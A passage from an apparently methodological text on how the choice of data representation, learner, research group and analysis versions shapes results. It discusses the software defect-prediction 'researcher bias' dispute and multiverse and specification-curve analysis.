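A similar interaction share can also arise when the better learner changes with the representation. In the chemistry experiment on fat-solubility, the random forest beat TabPFN with fingerprints (errors of 0.851 and 0.903) and lost to it with descriptors (0.747 and 0.646). The same calculation gives 83 per cent for the representation, 1.5 per cent for the learner and 15 per cent for the interaction. The learner's share is small because the two preferences nearly cancel in the average, not because the choice of learner hardly matters. In the grid above, B wins either way. The shares do not show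 this difference, but the scores do.

The shares also depend on which options are in the grid. If we change only learner A, replacing it with a program that guesses and scores 50 with either set of features, the learner's share rises from 21 to 96 per cent. If we instead keep both learners and replace the raw features with useless ones, so that both learners score 50 with them, the representation accounts for nearly all the variation.

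| Grid | Representation | Learner | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| Learner A replaced by a guesser | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Raw features replaced by useless ones | 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Original, measured in log-odds | 74% | 18% | 8% |

The last row converts the original scores to log odds. A learner that is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and some analysts prefer to compare the logarithms of such odds because moving from 88 to 90 per cent is harder than moving from 60 to 62. This change in how the results are written down raises the representation's share of the variation by ten points.

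Nobody would seriously include a guesser, but an outdated or badly tuned learner has the same effect to a lesser degree, and so does a crude set of features. The shares therefore depend on which alternatives someone tried. They are useful to a reader who knows those alternatives and would consider the same ones.

### The dispute over defect prediction

Software companies want to know which parts of a program probably contain bugs, so that testers can look there first. Many researchers have trained learners to predict this, with conflicting results. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher Bias*, pooled 600 results from 42 studies to find out why. Most of the features, which researchers in this field call *metrics*, describe the code itself, such as its size and complexity, while others describe how the code has changed or how experienced its developers are. The pooled results can therefore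 be used to compare representations and learners across the field.

The studies had reported their results on different scales, so Shepperd and colleagues converted them to the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because, if only 5 per cent of a program's parts are faulty, a learner that labels every part sound is right 95 per cent of the time. The typical coefficient was about 0.3, and some were below zero.

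They then calculated how much of the variation was associated with each of four factors: the learner, the metrics, the dataset and the group of researchers who did the work. Two researchers belonged to the same group if a chain of joint papers connected them, which gave 23 groups. The table gives the results for each factor alone and for a model with all four.

| Factor | By itself | All four together |
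|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Dataset | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Metrics | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Learner | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Research group and learner combined | | 6.6% |
| Research group and dataset combined | | 1.0% |
| Unexplained | | 43.6% |

The learner, which most of these studies had set out to compare, explained 1.3 per cent of the variance, while the research group explained 31 per cent. The paper concluded that "it matters more who does the work than what is done". It attributed this to differences in expertise between groups and to researchers unintentionally favouring the methods they expect to win. It recommended that researchers analyse results *blind*, without knowing which method produced which numbers.

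The dataset's share of the variation falls from 31.0 to 11.2 per cent because of the order of the calculation. When two factors overlap, the calculation assigns the variation they both explain to whichever comes first. The order would make no difference in a full grid, where every combination appears equally often, but the published studies provide only 600 results for 30,912 possible combinations of 23 research groups, 24 dataset families, 7 metrics and 8 learners. Shepperd and colleagues followed the usual practice of starting with the factor that explains most by itself. That was the research group, which explained 31.01 per cent, compared with 31.00 for the dataset.

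The order in which factors enter the analysis can change how much each appears to explain. Suppose that every result on dataset X is 20 and every result on dataset Y is 40, regardless of which group reports it. One group reports three results on X and one on Y, and another reports one on X and three on Y. If the dataset is entered first, the analysis correctly attributes 100 per cent of the variation to the dataset and none to the group. If the group is entered first, the analysis attributes 25 per cent to the group, because the groups' averages are 25 and 35.

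Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, argued that something like this had happened. They measured the association between factors on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. It was 0.65 between research group and metrics and 0.56 between research group and dataset, but only 0.21 between metrics and learner. Thirteen of the 23 groups had used a single family of datasets, and nine of those had used only NASA data, which come with only one kind of metric. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues repeated the analysis with the four factors in each of the 24 possible orders, research group and dataset tended to explain most when they came early, so either could appear to be the more important.

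Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then tried to separate the factors by keeping only the results from one family of datasets, the bug records of the programming tool Eclipse. Research group and metrics still overlapped there, so they fitted one model with the metrics and the learner and another with the research group and the learner. They reported *partial eta squared*, which is the variation associated with a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. They left out interactions in the first version of their comment, from 2015, but included them in the published version.

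| Model and factor | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and learner: metrics | 0.201 | 0.235 |
| Metrics and learner: learner | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| Metrics and learner: interaction | Not included | 0.162 |
| Group and learner: research group | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Group and learner: learner | 0.120 | 0.122 |

In both versions, the metrics had about twice the effect of the learner. In the published version, the interaction was also larger than the learner's own effect, so a learner's success on these data depended a good deal on the metrics it received. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues concluded that the differences between groups probably had more to do with each group reusing the same data and metrics than with bias.

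The original team, Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2018), objected in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* that the Eclipse results were only 126 of the 600 and came from only 7 of the 23 groups. The larger NASA subset had 351 results from 14 groups, and there the research group explained 21.2 per cent of the variation, the learner 4.9 per cent and their combination 7.8 per cent. For Eclipse, they calculated that the metrics explained 17.8 per cent, the research group 3.6 per cent and the learner 2.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They accepted that the order of the factors affects the shares, and that the research group probably stands in for things such as expertise and preferred techniques. They also agreed that researchers should try a wider range of data and metrics.

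All the results in the NASA subset used the same kind of metric, so they can show whether the research group mattered more than the learner, but not how much the metrics mattered. The metrics did vary in the Eclipse subset, and there they mattered most. The learner did not explain more than the research group or the metrics in any of these analyses.

That is fairly good evidence against the importance of the learner, at least in this field before 2011. It is weaker evidence for the importance of the representation, because 84.5 per cent of all the results used only metrics of the code itself, so the representation varied little. The share for the research group does not separate the two effects either, because it includes everything a group did without recording it, such as how it cleaned the data (a choice of representation) and tuned the learners (a choice of algorithm). A later comparison,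 Li, Lessmann and Baesens (2019), *Evaluating Software Defect Prediction Performance*, found that the results also depended heavily on how the researchers measured success and which statistical test they used, and that the ranking of learners varied with the software project.

### Running every defensible version

When published studies are pooled, nobody has planned the combinations. A *multiverse analysis*, like the one Schweinsberg and colleagues ran, avoids this problem because one team runs every defensible version of an analysis on the same data. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and pointed out that raw data do not determine a single dataset for analysis. Someone has to decide how to handle outliers, missing answers and borderline cases, and each combination of decisions produces a different dataset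 and possibly a different result.

Steegen and colleagues applied the method to a 2013 study that had linked women's fertility to their political attitudes, running between 120 and 210 versions of each analysis. Later multiverses have run to thousands and even billions of versions. The number grows quickly because the options at each step multiply. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, gives an example with three ways to measure the main variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two methods of estimation. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 versions, and an ordinary paper reports only one of them.

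Short and colleagues distinguish two standards for including a version. A version is *defensible* if it could pass peer review on its own. Two versions are *equivalent* if they are interchangeable for the purpose at hand, for instance because they measure the same thing. Researchers can score a memory test by the proportion of correct answers or by d′, which corrects for a tendency to say "yes". Both are common, but they measure different things, since someone who says "yes" to everything can get many answers right without remembering anything. A multiverse that includes both can show how much published results might disagree, but it combines answers to two different questions, which is a problem for someone who wants to know about memory.

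Each combination of options needs checking, as well as each option, because two choices that are reasonable separately can be unreasonable together. Short and colleagues give the example of removing outliers aggressively from a small sample and then fitting a complex model to the rest. They also recommend registering the list of versions in advance, so that nobody can drop the inconvenient ones later.

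Several free tools automate the mechanical work. With *Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020), the analyst writes the shared code once and marks where it could vary, and the program generates a separate script for every valid combination. For example, two cut-offs for excluding data, combined with one simple model and two forms of a complex model, produce six scripts. A diagram highlights the decisions that affect the result most, and the analyst can check how well each model fits the data. When Liu and colleagues used Boba on two published multiverses, this check revealed badly fitting models that changed what one could reasonably conclude. Other tools include the R packages specr and multiverse, and a program that picks a sample of versions when there are too many to run.

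Many of these tools draw a *specification curve*, which orders all the estimates from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one. The reader can then see whether the estimates at the low end all share one measure of the outcome. To test whether the whole curve could be due to chance, researchers commonly shuffle the variable of interest many times, which breaks any real link to the outcome, and compare the actual curve with the curves from the shuffled data.

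A curve in which nearly all the estimates agree can settle an argument. Julia Rohrer and two colleagues used such curves in 2017 to test whether birth order affects narrow personality traits, such as willingness to take risks. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of versions of the analysis showed no significant difference. The curves also showed which versions someone could have picked to report nearly any result.

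Agreement between versions of a dataset can be misleading when the versions are nearly the same. If two rules for excluding outliers remove the same three people, they produce the same dataset, and counting it twice makes the result look more robust than it is. Short and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting how similar the datasets are.

### Who writes the list

The people who run a multiverse analysis choose which versions to include, and their list is itself a representation of the problem, with the same difficulties as any other.

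If the effect is positive with two of the three measures and negative with the third, whatever the remaining choices, then 24 of the 36 versions in the earlier example, or 67 per cent, show a positive effect. If another team lists three slightly different forms of the third measure separately, there are five measures and 60 versions, and the 24 positive ones are only 40 per cent. The data and every estimate that appears on both lists are the same, but most versions now show a negative effect.

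This is the same problem as the colourful object, except that a measure is split into three instead of a word. Treating the share as a probability applies the principle of indifference to a list of analyses. Short and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat every result in a multiverse as a possibility and not to treat common results as more likely to be true. That advice is sound but hard to follow, since people naturally read a tall bar on a chart as a likely answer.

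Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a Multiverse Good For Anyway?*, describe a case where the conclusion depended on which versions of the analysis were run. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three large surveys of adolescents and concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their decisions, ran their own curve on the same surveys in 2022, and found a substantial negative link for girls when they looked specifically at social media. Both teams ran many versions, and neither convinced the other. Part of the disagreement is about the question, because "digital technology" includes much more than social media.

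Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that researchers often treat choices as arbitrary when they are not. A common example is the choice of which variables to adjust for. Someone studying whether exercise improves health could adjust for body weight or not. Adjusting removes any effect exercise has through weight loss, so the two versions answer different questions. A specification curve that includes both makes this difference look like uncertainty about a single question. Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting decisions into those where the options are equivalent, those where they are not, and those where nobody is sure. Only equivalent options belong together in an ordinary multiverse, while uncertain ones call for an openly exploratory analysis.

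In 2025 Katrin Auspurg raised the same objection to a large multiverse analysis in political science that she and Josef Brüderl had raised to the red-card experiment. Once she settled on a clear question, many of the models no longer made sense, and those models had produced much of the variation. Rohrer and colleagues accept this objection when the aim is to answer a question about the world. But they argue that someone criticising a published study can legitimately include models that answer different questions, as long as the original researchers might plausibly have used them.

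Sorting the decisions takes judgement about the subject, and a team could decide that two options are equivalent because they give the answer it wants. One remedy is to collect the options from many experts. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a procedure for this and demonstrates it on a large international study of how one word primes people to recognise another. This makes it harder for one team to leave out the versions it dislikes. It does not help when the whole field shares a habit, because no expert would suggest the missing option. For example, a list drawn only from the OpenAI agents in the experiment on trading volume would have barely mentioned dollars.

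This objection has no full answer because there is no complete list of representations to check against. It matters more when the versions in a multiverse analysis agree, because agreement shows only that the listed choices make no difference. If the versions disagree, the conclusion depends on the choices in the list, and a longer list cannot change that, although someone may still reject a version as indefensible.

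### When the conclusion changes

If the test shows that a conclusion depends on the representation, there are four reasonable responses. The right one depends on why the representations give different results and how the conclusion will be used.

If the versions answer different questions, or one is clearly worse for the purpose, researchers should choose one and defend the choice. The hospital programme existed to help sick people, which was a reason to count chronic conditions rather than predict costs, however accurate the cost predictions were. The reason has to come from outside the results and be one that would have persuaded a sceptic before anyone ran the analysis, which rules out "this version gave the largest effect". Researchers can register the choice in advance to prove that it came first.

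Averaging works well when the versions are competing estimates of the same quantity and someone needs a single number to act on. Suppose two equally sensible ways of filling in missing answers give effects of 2 and 3 points. If either is right, planning for 2.5 is off by half a point, while picking the wrong one is off by a full point. Boba can weight models by how well they fit the data, so that a poor model counts for less. But fit cannot be used to compare models that predict different things, and it does not show whether a measure stands for the right concept. Averaging is badly misleading when the versions answer different questions. The average of the fund's trading volume trends in dollars and in shares is a rise of 0.75 per cent a year, which is true of neither.

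A more cautious response is to keep only the claims that hold in every version. This is best when a false claim would do more harm than no claim, or when the audience disagrees about the representation and would reject any argument that relied on one. The direction of an effect often stays the same across versions when its size changes, and a paper can then report the direction alone. But adding a version can remove claims and never restore them, so one foolish version can rule out every claim. If every change of representation counts as a version, then by Halpern and Koller's theorem almost no claims remain except those that follow logically. The response therefore works only if people first agree which changes of representation should make no difference.

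Reporting the range is right when the versions are all reasonable, nobody has grounds for choosing among them, and readers will use the answer for different purposes. The range is more useful if it is reported with the choice that causes it, such as "up 6.1 per cent in dollars, down 4.6 per cent in shares". The range is probably too narrow. Rohrer and colleagues compare the multiverse to the textbook formula for a poll's margin of error, which ignores people who refuse to answer or misunderstand the question. The formula is useful if readers treat it as a minimum for the uncertainty.

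A range of estimates may be enough to make a decision. If a training scheme pays for itself whenever it raises output by more than 1 per cent, and the estimates run from 2 to 4, the scheme is worth running whichever representation is used. If they run from 0 to 4, the decision depends on the representation, and the next step is to find out which choice produces the low estimates and whether there is a good reason to accept or reject it.

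An analysis can also use different responses for different choices. A hospital could defend health as its target because that is what the programme is for. It could then report how the list of patients changes with different ways of counting illness, and first enrol the patients who are on every version.
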